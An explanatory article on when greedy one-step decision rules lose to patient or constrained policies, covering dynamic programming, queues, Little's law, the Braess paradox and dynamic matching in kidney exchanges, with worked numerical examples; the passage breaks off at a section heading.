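# When greedy step-by-step optimization loses to patient or constrained policies

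## Greedy, patient and constrained policies

In a sequential decision problem, a decision-maker acts repeatedly, and each action changes what is possible later. Hospital networks that match kidney donors to patients, taxi dispatchers, and AI agents (programs that take a series of actions toward a goal) all face such problems. A greedy policy, the simplest kind, takes whichever action is best at the current step. It is fast and needs no forecast, and in some systems no policy does better. In others, it does much worse than a policy that waits or one that turns down profitable actions. Most of the exact results concern matching markets, where participants wait for a suitable partner, and queues, where jobs wait for a server.

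### States, rewards and the value of the future

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, such as who is waiting or how much stock remains. In each state, the decision maker picks an action, receives a reward (a number, which may be negative) and moves to a new state, which often depends partly on chance. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The horizon is the number of future steps the decision takes into account.

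Planning a whole sequence of actions in advance quickly becomes impractical because three possible actions at each of 20 steps already make about 3.5 billion sequences. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, pointed out that we need only a rule that gives the right action for the current state, since the next decision can wait until the next state is known. By his principle of optimality, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to.

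That principle turns a long problem into a chain of one-step problems, linked by the value function, which gives the expected total future reward from a given state under a given policy. For the best possible policy the link is the Bellman equation:

V\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

The current state is s, a is an action, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to the next state s′, and Σ sums over all possible s′. V\* is the value under the best policy. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now.

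The word "greedy" has two meanings. From here on, "greedy policy" means a rule that maximizes r(s, a) alone and ignores later effects. Computer scientists also call a rule greedy "with respect to" a value function when it maximizes the whole bracket, immediate reward plus the value of the next state. This second rule also looks only one step ahead, but if the values are right, they account for all later rewards. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* give the standard theorem that any policy greedy with respect to the optimal value function is optimal.

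Suppose an owner has a single unit to sell, and a buyer offers 5 now. With probability q, another buyer comes tomorrow and pays 10. If nobody comes, the unit is worth nothing. There is no discounting. The greedy policy sells now whatever q is, because selling brings in 5 today and holding brings in 0. The rule "hold the unit" earns 10q on average, which is 6 at q = 0.6 and 4 at q = 0.4. An owner who uses the Bellman equation compares 5 with 10q, holds when q is above one half and sells when it is below, and so gets the higher average revenue in both cases.

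Holding the unit is a patient policy because it delays an available match in the hope of better use later. A constrained policy forbids some available actions whatever their immediate reward. A manager who banned sales today would be using one, with the same result. Neither policy depends on q, so each is right on only one side of the break-even point. A general preference for patience or greed is therefore of little use until someone has measured which side a system is on.

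A rule that uses only present quantities can sometimes be optimal if it uses the right ones. Bellman's example has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one delicate machine. Each use of the machine either brings up a fixed share of the gold in the chosen mine or wrecks the machine permanently. Suppose the machine survives half the time in Anaconda and then brings up 100, while in Bonanza it survives nine times in ten and brings up 50. The expected hauls are 50 and 45, so the greedy policy starts in Anaconda. One dig there followed by one in Bonanza yields 50 + 0.5 × 45 = 72.5 on average. The reverse order yields 45 + 0.9 × 50 = 90 and leaves the mines and the machine's chances the same as the first order would. Bellman instead divides the immediate expected gain by the immediate expected loss, which here is the chance of wrecking the machine. The result is 100 for Anaconda and 450 for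 Bonanza, so the machine should go to Bonanza first. He added that this intuitive rule fails in more complicated problems, citing a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro.

Outside such cases, the decision maker needs estimates of future value, and these will be somewhat wrong. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves that if every estimated value lies within ε of the true optimal value, a policy that is greedy with respect to the estimates loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ). The 2 arises because the estimate can be ε too high for the state the policy moves to and ε too low for the best alternative. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up such errors over all later steps. The bound is 18 times ε at γ = 0.9 and 198 times ε at γ = 0.99. These are worst cases, but they show that a small error in the values can lead to a larger loss when the distant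 future counts for more.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation from known probabilities and rewards, from reinforcement learning, which estimates values from sampled experience. Reinforcement learning can handle problems far too large for dynamic programming, but it can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that something is wrong. In markets and queues, the value estimates often take the form of potentials or shadow prices, which represent the future value of a waiting participant or a spare unit of capacity.

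### Arrivals, load and Little's law

In most of these systems, participants arrive at random. The usual model, the Poisson process, fixes an average rate and makes the chance of an arrival in the next minute independent of all earlier arrivals. The load is the average work that arrives per unit of time, divided by the work the server can do in that time. If a filling station has one pump and an average of 15 cars arrive per hour, each needing three minutes, then 45 minutes of work arrive per hour and the load is 0.75.

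A system is stable if its queues do not grow without limit. With 24 cars an hour the load would be 1.2, and the line would lengthen by about four cars every hour for as long as drivers kept joining. But the line can get long even when the load is below 1. If service times also vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, the average number of cars at the station is the load divided by one minus the load. That makes 3 cars at a load of 0.75, 9 at 0.9, and 19 at 0.95. A policy that wastes a little of the server's time therefore adds few cars to the line in a quiet system but many in a busy one.

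Under Little's law, L = λW, the average number of items in a system (L) equals the average arrival rate (λ) times the average time each item spends there (W). If a station has 3 cars present on average and 15 arriving per hour, cars spend an average of 3/15 of an hour, or 12 minutes, there.

A supermarket, an example from *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011), illustrates the short proof. Suppose the store is open for 16 hours, starts and ends the day empty, and has 1,600 customers who spend a total of 800 hours inside. Dividing the 800 customer-hours by 16 hours gives an average of 50 people in the store. Dividing them by 1,600 customers gives an average visit of half an hour. Customers arrive at an average rate of 100 per hour, and multiplying that rate by the average visit gives the same 50 people. Both averages come from the same total because each minute a customer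 spends in the store counts toward both the number of people inside and the time spent there. The law therefore holds for any order of service, and even when arrivals bunch up around noon.

By Little's law, a matching program with 10 arrivals a week that makes each participant wait three weeks longer will have 30 more people in its pool. Patient policies use the wait to build a larger pool, which offers more possible matches, but the drawback is that 30 more people are waiting at any time. Little's law shows only that the program can't have the larger pool at the same arrival rate without the longer wait, not whether the additional possible matches outweigh that drawback.

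### When removing options can help

Removing options can never help a perfect optimizer, because anything a decision maker can do under a restriction is also possible without it. This makes it puzzling that a constrained policy could do better than an unconstrained one. Economists use the same idea in the theory of choice. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies people who choose a menu now and an item from it later, and who consider every menu at least as good as any of its subsets. They may even strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone, and Kreps shows that such people behave as if they are unsure about their future tastes.

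Yet well-run systems have many restrictions that appear to work. If a restriction raises the total, the optimizer must be imperfect in some way. It may consider too few steps, lack information or computing power, share the system with others who decide separately, or pursue a faulty reward.

The clearest case is a horizon that is too short. In the one-unit example at q = 0.6, a ban on selling today raises the return from 5 to 6 for an owner who looks only at today's receipts. An owner who compares 5 with 6 would hold the unit anyway, so the ban makes no difference. At q = 0.4, the ban costs both owners 1. In AI, a short horizon can be deliberate. Myopic optimization trains a system by crediting each action only with the reward of its own step.

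An owner who does not know q but makes the best use of the available evidence gains from a ban only if whoever designed it knew something more. *The Parametric Cost Function Approximation* (Powell and Ghadimi, 2022) describes how industry uses restrictions to bring such knowledge into decisions. Academics have long criticized grid operators, airlines and retailers for planning with models that treat a forecast as certain, but practitioners also adjust those models. For example, grid operators require reserve generating capacity, supply chains keep buffer stocks, and hospitals hold supplies of O-minus blood, which any patient can receive.

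Powell and Ghadimi turn this habit into a method. An expert first chooses the form of the adjustment, such as "keep at least θ units in reserve". A simulator with realistic randomness then runs the simple model many times with different values of θ to find the best one to use. The hard work happens beforehand, so the daily decision stays as easy as it was. They reply to critics that more elaborate methods also solve approximations of the real problem, and that an optimal solution to an approximate problem is not an optimal policy. They do not claim that the method works for every problem, and it depends on someone who understands the problem well enough to choose a sensible restriction.

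Limited attention can make extra options harmful even without uncertainty about the future. In a model by Spears, a chooser considers only part of the menu, and a longer menu can shrink that part. She may then overlook the best item, so if she knows this about herself, she can prefer either of two menus to the two combined.

A different problem arises when each participant calculates correctly, but only for himself. *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) analyzes customers who see a queue and decide whether to join. Suppose service is worth 10 to each customer, waiting costs 1 per average service time, and customers arrive as fast as the server can work. Each customer joins if the expected wait costs no more than 10, so the queue can grow to 10 people, including the one being served. The customers as a group would do best with a limit of 4, which by Naor's formula gives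 them a combined gain of 6 per average service time, against about 4.1 without it. The gain is lower without the limit because each person who joins delays those who come later and has no reason to take that delay into account.

A toll between 5 and 6 would have the same effect as the limit. Naor remarked that a limit would need careful explaining to the participants, since it appears to contradict "common sense". He also showed that an agency that maximizes its own toll revenue tends to charge too much. With these numbers, it would charge 8 and limit the queue to 2, for a combined gain of about 5.7. That is still better than no toll, though this ranking depends on the numbers.

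On a road network, drivers who each pick the fastest route can all end up with longer trips. Suppose 4,000 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has a stretch that always takes 45 minutes and a stretch that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly and need 65 minutes. Then a new link that takes no time to cross joins the two stretches that slow with traffic, letting drivers skip both 45-minute stretches. The first driver to use it needs only 40 minutes, so others follow, until everyone uses it and needs 80 minutes. Going back to an old route would take 85 minutes, so nobody does. Closing the link would save each driver 15 minutes.

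This is the Braess paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Virtual Center for Supernetworks' *The Braess Paradox* gives a real case: traffic in New York improved when the city closed 42nd Street, although planners had expected gridlock. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) treats the general problem, in which each user takes the fastest available path and no authority assigns routes. The link in the example does harm only when drivers choose their routes separately. A dispatcher who assigned routes would have no reason to close it, because sending 500 of the 4,000 cars across it lowers the average travel time to about 64.7 minutes, slightly better than without the link.

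When the reward is faulty, better optimization can make the outcome worse. In the single-unit example with q = 0.6, suppose a clerk sells the unit for a commission on the recorded price. Half of tomorrow's buyers will return the unit for a full refund, when it is worthless, but the clerk keeps the commission. The expected recorded price from holding is 6, so a clerk who calculates perfectly holds, and the owner receives 3 on average. The owner would receive 5 if holding were banned or if the clerk were greedy and ignored tomorrow. A longer horizon or a more accurate estimate of q would not help, because the clerk already maximizes the recorded price, which is the wrong quantity.

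## Waiting before matching

When a planner matches two people in a matching market, neither is available to anyone who arrives later. A greedy policy ignores this loss, which depends on how often a later participant goes without a partner because the planner matched that partner too early. Akbarpour, Li and Oveis Gharan analyzed the problem in a simple model in *Thickness and Information in Dynamic Matching Markets* (2020). Their earlier draft, *Dynamic Matching Market Design* (2014), gives the proofs and a worked example.

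### The model

Participants arrive as a Poisson process with an average rate of m per period. Any two are compatible with probability d/m, independently of other pairs. Each can stay for an exponentially distributed time that averages one period. When that time runs out, the participant becomes critical, and the planner has one last chance to find them a match before they leave. In a kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, a patient could become critical by growing too ill for a transplant.

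All matches are equally good, and the basic model has no penalty for waiting. The planner therefore only wants to minimize the loss, the share of participants who leave unmatched.

If the planner never matched anyone, the pool would hold m people on average by Little's law, since m arrive per period and each stays for one period. A participant would then have about d compatible partners in the pool. In the draft's example, 1,000 people arrive per period and any two are compatible with probability 1/50, so d is 20.

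The state in this problem is the network of who is waiting and who is compatible with whom. Even with 30 arrivals per period, there are more than 10^98 states, too many to solve the Bellman equation directly. Akbarpour and colleagues studied two simple rules, Greedy and Patient, and compared them with limits that no rule can beat.

### Matching on arrival

Under Greedy, the planner acts only when someone arrives. If anyone in the pool is compatible with the newcomer, the planner matches the two immediately and both leave. Otherwise the newcomer joins the pool.

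As a result, no two members of the pool are compatible. Each member joined only because the planner found no partner for them among those already waiting, and the planner has since checked every later arrival against them. A participant who becomes critical therefore has no possible partner in the pool, so the planner can't help even with advance warning.

Each of the z people in the pool becomes critical at an average rate of one per period, so z people leave unmatched per period and the loss is z/m. The pool grows by one when a newcomer finds no partner, which has probability (1 − d/m)^z. It shrinks by one when a newcomer does find a partner or a member's time runs out. Growth and shrinkage balance when

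2m(1 − d/m)^z = m + z

With 1,000 arrivals and d = 20, z is about 33, so roughly 33 of every 1,000 participants leave unmatched. For large markets, Akbarpour and colleagues prove that the loss under Greedy is at most ln(2)/d, or 3.5% here. They also prove that it is at least 1/(2d + 1 + d²/m), or 2.4%.

### Matching at the last moment

Under Patient, newcomers join the pool. When someone becomes critical, the planner picks a compatible person from the pool at random, and the pair leaves. If no one is compatible, the critical participant leaves unmatched.

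With z people in the pool, z become critical per period, and each leaves either alone or with one partner, so between z and 2z people leave per period. In the long run this must equal the m who arrive, so the pool holds between m/2 and m people. The chance that none of m/2 people is compatible with a given participant is (1 − d/m)^(m/2), which is at most e^(−d/2). When nearly every critical participant finds a partner, only about half of all participants ever become critical, because the rest leave earlier as someone's partner. This lowers the bound on the loss to ½e^(−d/2).

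In the example, a million people arrive over 1,000 periods. The lower bound for Greedy is 1/41.4 of them, or about 24,155 people leaving unmatched; the draft gives a slightly lower figure of 23,800. The bound for Patient is half of e^(−10), or 22.7 in a million, which the draft gives as no more than 23. This bound leaves out terms that vanish only as the market grows, so 23 is approximate for a market of this size. If d were 40, the lower bound for Greedy would fall by about half, while the bound for Patient would fall to one in a billion.

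Economists call a market thick when many potential partners are present at once. The pool in the example averages about 500 people under Patient and 33 under Greedy. By Little's law, the average wait is half a period under Patient and about a thirtieth of a period under Greedy.

Comparing the shares of people who go unmatched makes the difference look as large as possible. The share who find a match rises from about 97% to more than 99.99%, a gain of about three percentage points. *Matching in Dynamic Imbalanced Markets* (2018), which views greedy matching for kidney exchange more favorably, objects that the ratio between loss rates is not directly related to participants' expected utility. A three-point gain matters a great deal if unmatched people die, but it may not justify a much longer wait if they can try again next week.

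The model also assumes that the planner immediately sees who is compatible with whom. In markets where people must search for themselves, greater thickness can lower the matching rate. *Higher Market Thickness Reduces Matching Rate in Online Platforms* found that doubling the size of the market on a platform for travelers and hosts lowered the rate of confirmed bookings per traveler by 15.4% and hosts' occupancy by 15.9%. Travelers searched 18.3% more intensively, but the platform still lost 5.6% of its potential matches.

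### Knowing who is about to leave

Patient works only if the planner can tell who is critical. Without that information, the planner cannot time matches to just before participants leave, so those whose time runs out leave unmatched under any rule. The loss is then z/m, as under Greedy, and it grows with the size of the pool.

A small pool doesn't solve the problem either, because it offers newcomers few partners. In a large market, the chance that a newcomer finds nobody compatible on arrival is at least 1 − zd/m. After that, compatible people arrive at rate d and the newcomer's time runs out at rate 1, so the probability that time runs out before a compatible person arrives is 1/(d + 1). The loss is therefore at least (1 − zd/m)/(d + 1). This bound falls as the pool grows, while z/m rises. Both equal 1/(2d + 1) when z = m/(2d + 1).

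No planner without departure information can get below that level, no matter how long participants wait or how much computing power it has. At d = 20, the maximum loss under Greedy is only about 1.4 times as high. Departure information is useless without waiting, because a critical participant in Greedy's pool has no possible partner. Akbarpour and colleagues presented the benefit of waiting as their main insight in the 2014 draft. In the abstract of the 2020 version, they make that benefit conditional on identifying who is about to depart, and state that greedy matching is otherwise close to optimal.

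The planner doesn't need to predict far ahead. The draft gives the MELD score as an example of suitable information. It predicts whether a patient with chronic liver disease will die within three months, and the American organ transplant network already uses it to set priorities.

The exponential distribution makes the planner's task harder. A participant who has waited a long time is no more likely to leave next than one who has just arrived, so the planner can't infer urgency from waiting time. Many participants also leave very early. At d = 20, a compatible newcomer arrives every twentieth of a period on average, and about 5% of participants run out of time within that interval.

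Bäumler, Bullinger and colleagues (2022) show in *Superiority of Instantaneous Decisions in Thin Dynamic Matching Markets* that Patient's advantage over Greedy depends heavily on this assumption. If every participant stays for some guaranteed minimum time, the loss under Greedy also becomes exponentially small, even though the planner has no departure information and the pool stays small. In their simulations, Greedy and Patient had identical losses when everyone could stay equally long. They suggest securing a minimum stay with an entry or cancellation fee, which may work for traders but can't prevent a patient from becoming too ill for surgery.

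*Dynamic Matching with Abandonment* (2026) studies a market with many types of participants, where rewards vary by match and the planner learns of a departure only after it happens. *A Learning-Based Hybrid Decision Framework for Matching Systems with User Departure Detection* (2026) proposes estimating the distribution of departure times from recent data and using the estimate to choose between Greedy and Patient for the next period.

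### Timing compared with a wider search

Under both rules, the planner considers only one participant's possible partners, which can waste matches. Suppose Ben is critical and compatible with Ann and Carl. Ann has no other possible partner, but Carl could also be matched with Dana. The planner should pair Ben with Ann and keep Carl for Dana, but under Patient, the planner picks between Ann and Carl at random.

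A planner who analyzed the whole network could avoid such mistakes, but the gain is limited. Without departure information, Greedy leaves about 33,000 of the example's million participants unmatched, and even the best possible algorithm would leave at least 24,155. Analyzing the whole network would therefore match at most about 9,000 more people. Switching to Patient, which needs departure information, would match nearly all 33,000. Akbarpour and colleagues conclude that a planner with a limited budget should spend it on predicting departures rather than on supercomputers and expert algorithm designers.

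Information about the network helps even less once the planner has departure information. The lower bound on the loss with complete knowledge of the future is e^(−d)/(d + 1), or about one in ten billion at d = 20. That is far below the bound for Patient in relative terms, but a better policy could save at most about 23 more people in a million.

### Shorter waits

The draft also describes a compromise called Patient(α). Each participant gets a random alarm that rings after α periods on average, and the planner tries to match them when it rings or when they become critical, whichever comes first. For simplicity, Akbarpour and colleagues assume that if this attempt fails, the participant is never matched later. The rule is close to Greedy when α is small and becomes Patient when α is very large.

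With α = 1, alarms ring as often as stays run out, so attempts to match come twice as fast as under Patient. The market then behaves like one under Patient with periods half as long, 500 arrivals per period and d = 10. The bound on the loss becomes ½e^(−5), about 3,400 in a million, which is 14% of the lower bound for Greedy (the draft gives 13%).

The three rules compare as follows in the example if a period is one year. The pool sizes and waits come from balancing arrivals against departures.

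| Rule | Average pool | Average wait | Unmatched per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 33 | 12 days | about 33,000 |
| Patient(1) | 250 | 3 months | at most about 3,400 |
| Patient | 500 | 6 months | at most about 23 |

Waiting three months on average thus brings nearly all of the benefit. But Patient(α) still relies on departure information. Without it, a planner who delayed each match by a random time would face the same 2.4% lower bound as before.

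### The cost of waiting

To account for impatience, Akbarpour and colleagues value a match after a wait of s periods at e^(−δs), where δ is the rate per period at which a match loses value. Under Patient, a participant's own time runs out at rate 1, and they leave the pool at a rate of nearly 1 to match with someone else whose time has run out, so the average value of a match is about 2/(2 + δ). Under Greedy, the average value per participant can't exceed 1 − 1/(2d + 1), because at least 1/(2d + 1) of participants go unmatched.

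Patient is therefore at least as good as Greedy whenever δ is at most 1/(2d), which is 2.5% of a match's value per period at d = 20. Some version of Patient(α) does at least as well as Greedy up to δ = 1/(6 ln d), or 5.6% at the same d. Both limits are conservative because they assume that matches under Greedy involve no waiting and that Greedy's loss is as low as the bound allows. Greedy is better when δ is large enough.

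Waiting can also help when some matches are better than others. Baccara, Lee and Yariv (2020), in *Optimal dynamic matching*, find that the best rule in their model is a threshold policy, in which the planner matches well-suited pairs immediately and lets ill-suited ones accumulate up to a set number. When participants decide for themselves, they follow a similar pattern, but the queues are too long, much as in Naor's model, where customers ignore the delay they cause others.

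*Maximizing Efficiency in Dynamic Matching Markets* (Ashlagi, Burq and colleagues, 2018) assumes even less about the market. Match values can differ for every pair, participants leave after a fixed time, and the planner knows nothing in advance about arrivals or values. Even so, an algorithm that makes a random subset of participants wait until just before they leave achieves at least a quarter of the best possible total value.

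### False claims of urgency

Often only the participants know how urgent their own cases are. If the planner relies on their reports, they may claim to be critical to get a match sooner. To deter this, the draft proposes that the planner try once to match anyone who reports being critical, and never again if that attempt fails.

A participant who claims urgency on arrival can match only with someone already in the pool, and fails to find a partner with probability about e^(−d/2). One who tells the truth may also be matched later if someone else becomes critical first, which roughly halves the probability of failure. Akbarpour and colleagues prove that in a large market, honesty is almost the best strategy if everyone else is honest and δ is at most e^(−d/2).

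At d = 20, that limit is less than 0.005% of a match's value per period, about 550 times stricter than the 2.5% at which Patient is still worthwhile for the group. The market finds partners so reliably that honesty improves a participant's chance of a match by only about 23 in a million, and almost any loss from waiting outweighs that gain. The proof also requires that participants can't see the pool. Someone who knew that a compatible partner was waiting, or that the pool was unusually large, would have a reason to lie.

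### Markets with two sides

Many markets match members of two groups, such as riders with drivers or workers with jobs. *Dynamic Bipartite Matching Market with Arrivals and Departures* (Kakimura and Zhu, 2021) adapts the model to these markets. If both groups arrive at the same rate and a member of either can prompt a match, the earlier result still holds, and the loss falls exponentially as d rises under Patient but only about as fast as 1/d under Greedy. Without departure information, Greedy is again close to the best possible.

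The benefit of waiting disappears if only one side can choose matches. On some freight exchanges, for example, carriers choose shipments but shippers can't choose carriers. Each carrier then gets one attempt to match, on arrival under Greedy or on departure under Patient. A shipper who is about to leave doesn't trigger an attempt.

When 1,000 carriers and 1,000 shippers arrive per period and any given pair has a 1/50 chance of being compatible, carriers make about 1,000 attempts per period under both rules and reduce the pool of shippers to about 110. About 11% of attempts then fail, and about 11% of each side leaves unmatched. Waiting produces a large pool of carriers, but they need shippers, who remain scarce.

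Unequal arrival rates cause a loss that no rule can prevent. If 1,200 riders and 800 drivers arrive per period, at least 400 of the 2,000 participants must leave unmatched. Kakimura and Zhu prove a much lower upper bound on the drivers' loss under Patient than under Greedy, but in this example the drivers do well under Greedy too. At least 400 riders leave unmatched per period, so the pool must hold at least 400 riders on average, and the chance that an arriving driver is compatible with none of 400 riders is about 3 in 10,000. The surplus of riders makes the market thick for drivers even when no one delays a match.

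## When matching at once does as well or better

Kidney exchanges, like the market with too many riders, have a surplus of one kind of participant. *Matching in Dynamic Imbalanced Markets*, by Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack, proves that in a large exchange of this kind, greedy matching comes arbitrarily close to both the best chance of a match and the shortest wait that any policy could give each type of participant.

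### Easy and hard pairs

Each participant in a kidney exchange is a pair, a patient and an incompatible donor. By blood type, an O donor can give to anyone, but an O patient can receive only from an O donor. A pair with an A patient and an O donor is therefore easy to match, while one with an O patient and an A donor is hard to match, and two of these hard pairs can't help each other. Hard pairs outnumber easy ones because an A patient with an O donor usually gets that donor's kidney directly. They need the exchange only if their tissue types are incompatible, whereas an O patient with an A donor always needs it.

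In the model, easy pairs can match with either type and hard pairs only with easy ones. Data on 4,992 American pairs support the distinction. Only about 5.5% of them had no possible partner, yet the largest possible set of two-way swaps included about 60%. Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack prove that no model with identical participants can reproduce both facts in a large market, because in such a model, once everyone has a possible partner, a planner can match nearly everyone at the same time.

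A ceiling of 60% implies that about 30% of pairs are easy, each matched with a hard one. The National Kidney Registry (NKR), an American exchange, receives about one pair a day, and a pair that finds no match stays for 360 days on average. In 360 days, about 108 easy and 252 hard pairs arrive. Even a perfect planner can match at most 108 of the hard pairs, so at least 144 must leave unmatched. Under Greedy, the pool must hold about 144 hard pairs for that many to run out of time in 360 days.

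That pool already provides the market thickness that waiting was meant to create. In the version of the model fitted to the registry's data, a newly arrived easy pair has a 3.7% chance of being compatible with any given hard pair. With 144 hard pairs in the pool, the chance that none is compatible is about 0.4%. Nearly every easy pair therefore matches with a hard one on arrival, as long as the planner prefers hard partners when there is a choice.

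In a large market, Patient makes almost exactly the same number of matches as Greedy. Hard pairs become critical so often that each easy newcomer soon matches with one. But under Patient a hard pair leaves only when its time runs out, so the pool holds all 252 hard pairs and their average wait is 360 days. By Little's law, the average wait under Greedy is 144/252 of 360 days, or about 206. The planner's advance knowledge of departures therefore adds almost no matches, and hard pairs wait about 155 days longer.

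### Matching in batches

Many exchanges use a batching policy, collecting participants for a fixed interval and then making as many matches as possible. Exchanges in Britain and the Netherlands have matched every three months. American platforms moved from roughly monthly to daily matching in about a decade, partly because they compete for pairs. Some practitioners feared that the change would harm the patients who are hardest to match.

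In a large market, batching does harm because some easy pairs leave before the next run. If x is the length of a batch divided by the average stay, the share of easy pairs that are still there for the next run is

(1 − e^(−x)) / x

Hard-to-match pairs need easy-to-match partners, so their matches fall by the same proportion. For short batches, the loss is about x/2, where x is the batch length divided by the average stay, because a newcomer waits half a batch on average for the next run. The 2019 draft of *Matching in Dynamic Imbalanced Markets* uses this approximation and gives a loss of 4.2% for monthly batches and one-year stays. The exact formula gives 4.05% for monthly batches and 11.5% for quarterly ones.

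Batching also lengthens waits. With monthly batches, easy pairs wait about 15 days instead of almost none, and hard pairs wait about 6 days longer than under Greedy because fewer of them match and more remain in the pool.

These formulas describe very large markets. In simulations of a much smaller one, with an arrival every four days, batches longer than a day still matched fewer pairs than Greedy, and shorter ones matched practically the same number. Batching can do better when the parameters are chosen to favor it. Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack give an example with equal numbers of easy and hard participants, in which any two easy ones are compatible but an easy and a hard one are compatible only 2% of the time. Greedy matches many easy participants with each other, leaving fewer for the hard ones, and a two-day batch matches about 2.6% more people. The advantage disappears as the market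 grows or as hard participants outnumber easy ones.

### The kidney registry test

Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack ran simulations to see whether a real exchange is large enough for the theory to apply. They used data on 1,881 pairs that had joined the NKR between July 2007 and December 2014. Pairs were drawn at random, at an average of one a day, and their recorded blood types, antigens and antibodies determined which were compatible. Stays followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 360 days. Each simulation ran until 10 million pairs had arrived.

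| Policy | Pairs matched | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 42.0% | 209 days |
| Weekly batches | 41.6% | 210 days |
| Monthly batches | 40.2% | 215 days |
| Batches every 60 days | 38.6% | 221 days |
| Patient | 43% | 283 days |

Greedy beat every batching policy on both measures. In an exchange of this size, it would match six or seven more pairs a year than monthly batches would. The 2019 draft, which used 1,364 pairs, summarized the comparison as 1.6% more transplants and 23 days faster. The 1.6% is a difference in percentage points, 43.1% against 41.5%. The 23-day difference covers only pairs that found a match, which waited an average of 92 days under Greedy and 115 with monthly batches. Across all pairs, the average wait differed by only 5 days.

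Patient matched about one percentage point more of the pairs than Greedy did at every market size, from one arrival every 100 days to four a day. At the registry's size, that means three or four more matched pairs a year, but the average wait grows by 74 days. A program might accept that tradeoff, but kidney exchanges generally can't get the departure information that Patient needs. Greedy also gave hard-to-match pairs, the ones practitioners worried about, a slightly better chance of a match than Patient did, and easy-to-match pairs a slightly worse chance.

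In the simulation, only 42% of the registry's pairs matched, far below the model's large-market limit of about 60%. Quadrupling the arrival rate raised the share matched under Greedy to 47.2%. Recruiting more pairs or merging exchanges therefore helps much more than making existing pairs wait.

The simulations leave out swaps among three pairs, chains that begin with an altruistic donor, and matches that fail at the final blood test. Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack cite separate simulations that include all three features, and there too, matching most frequently did best among the batching policies.

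### Why the two models disagree

The Patient policy had a large advantage in the model of Akbarpour and colleagues, who keep d, the average number of compatible arrivals per period, fixed as the market grows. This makes any two participants less likely to be compatible in a larger market. Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack instead keep the probability that two participants are compatible fixed. A market ten times as large then has ten times as many compatible arrivals, and the loss from matching early shrinks without any waiting.

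This difference matters more than the two types. In large simulated markets with a single type, Greedy remained the best policy when the probability of compatibility stayed fixed or fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the market's size. The trade-off returned only when the probability fell in inverse proportion to the size itself. Patient then produced more matches, and Greedy produced shorter waits.

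A fixed probability is the natural assumption for blood and tissue types, because whether two pairs are compatible doesn't depend on how many others have joined. But an actual exchange has only one size, and the deciding factor there is whether a newcomer is likely to find a partner in the pool that forms under Greedy, which a program can check from its own records.

### Thin markets

Bäumler and colleagues showed that a guaranteed minimum stay is enough to make greedy matching work, even when the pool is small. In the earlier example, with 1,000 arrivals per period and d = 20, Greedy left about 3.3% unmatched when stays were exponential and so had no guaranteed minimum.

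Now suppose everyone stays for exactly one period. The pool settles at about 34 people, because at that size a newcomer has an even chance of finding a partner. The 500 newcomers per period who find one all draw from this pool, so each person in it is matched at a rate of about 15 per period. The share who leave unmatched therefore falls to about two in ten million.

The pool is about as small as before, but now nobody leaves without having had many chances of a match.

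Waits under Greedy are also short, averaging about 3% of a period, whereas Patient keeps at least half of all participants waiting for their full stay. In the simulations, giving priority to whoever had the least time left improved Greedy only slightly. So a planner in such a market has little reason to collect data on who is about to leave, since collecting it can be costly and, for medical patients, ethically awkward.

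### Forbidding some matches and making the rest at once

So far we have assumed that all matches count equally. If rewards differ, a greedy policy can use up scarce participants on matches that only seem good at the time. One remedy is to wait. Another is to forbid certain kinds of match and make all others as soon as they become possible.

*Dynamic Type Matching* (2018) gives a sufficient condition under which the planner should match a pair of types at once in every period, whoever else is waiting. The condition is that the pair dominates every rival match that would use either type, meaning that saving one of the two for a different partner later could never gain more than it loses now.

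When no pair is so clearly superior, average arrival rates can show which matches to forbid. Take four types in a line, A, B, C and D, where only neighbors can match. They arrive at rates of 1.2, 1, 1 and 1.2 per hour. An A–B match is worth 1, a B–C match 1.5 and a C–D match 1. The planner chooses an hourly rate x for each kind of match to solve a linear program:

maximize x(AB) + 1.5 x(BC) + x(CD)

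subject to x(AB) ≤ 1.2, x(AB) + x(BC) ≤ 1, x(BC) + x(CD) ≤ 1, x(CD) ≤ 1.2

Under the constraints, no type can match faster than it arrives. The best plan is to make one A–B match and one C–D match an hour, for a reward of 2, and no B–C matches. A B–C match would earn 1.5 but use up a B and a C that could have earned 1 each by matching with an A and a D.

Shadow prices express the same comparison. One more B would allow one more A–B match, so a B has a shadow price of 1, and so does a C. Types A and D are in surplus, so their shadow prices are 0. The middle match, B–C, uses up participants worth 2 in total but is worth only 1.5, so the planner should forbid it. If it were worth more than 2, matching every B with a C at once would be best.

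The ban's practical effect depends on how long people stay. If they stay 100 hours on average, stocks of about 20 As and 20 Ds build up, because slightly more of them arrive each hour than the planner can use. Almost every B then finds an A on arrival, so a B is rarely waiting when a C arrives. Under a greedy policy with no ban, fewer than 1% of matches are B–C matches, and the reward is within half a percent of 2 an hour.

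Suppose instead that As and Ds leave immediately if they find no partner, while Bs and Cs wait as long as necessary. As and Ds never accumulate, so Bs and Cs often meet. The greedy policy makes a B–C match 45% of the time and earns a reward of 1.69 an hour. With the ban, every B and C eventually finds an outer partner, and the reward rises to 2. But an average of 10 people are then waiting, instead of about 1.1, so the ban is worthwhile only if each hour a person waits reduces the reward by less than about 0.035.

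If all four types leave almost immediately, the ban is a mistake. Two compatible people are so rarely present at the same time that a B who passes up a C will almost certainly leave unmatched. The middle match then provides about 38% of the total reward, and the ban would lose all of it. The linear program uses only average rates, so it produces the same ban in all three cases.

### How much a fixed rule can lose

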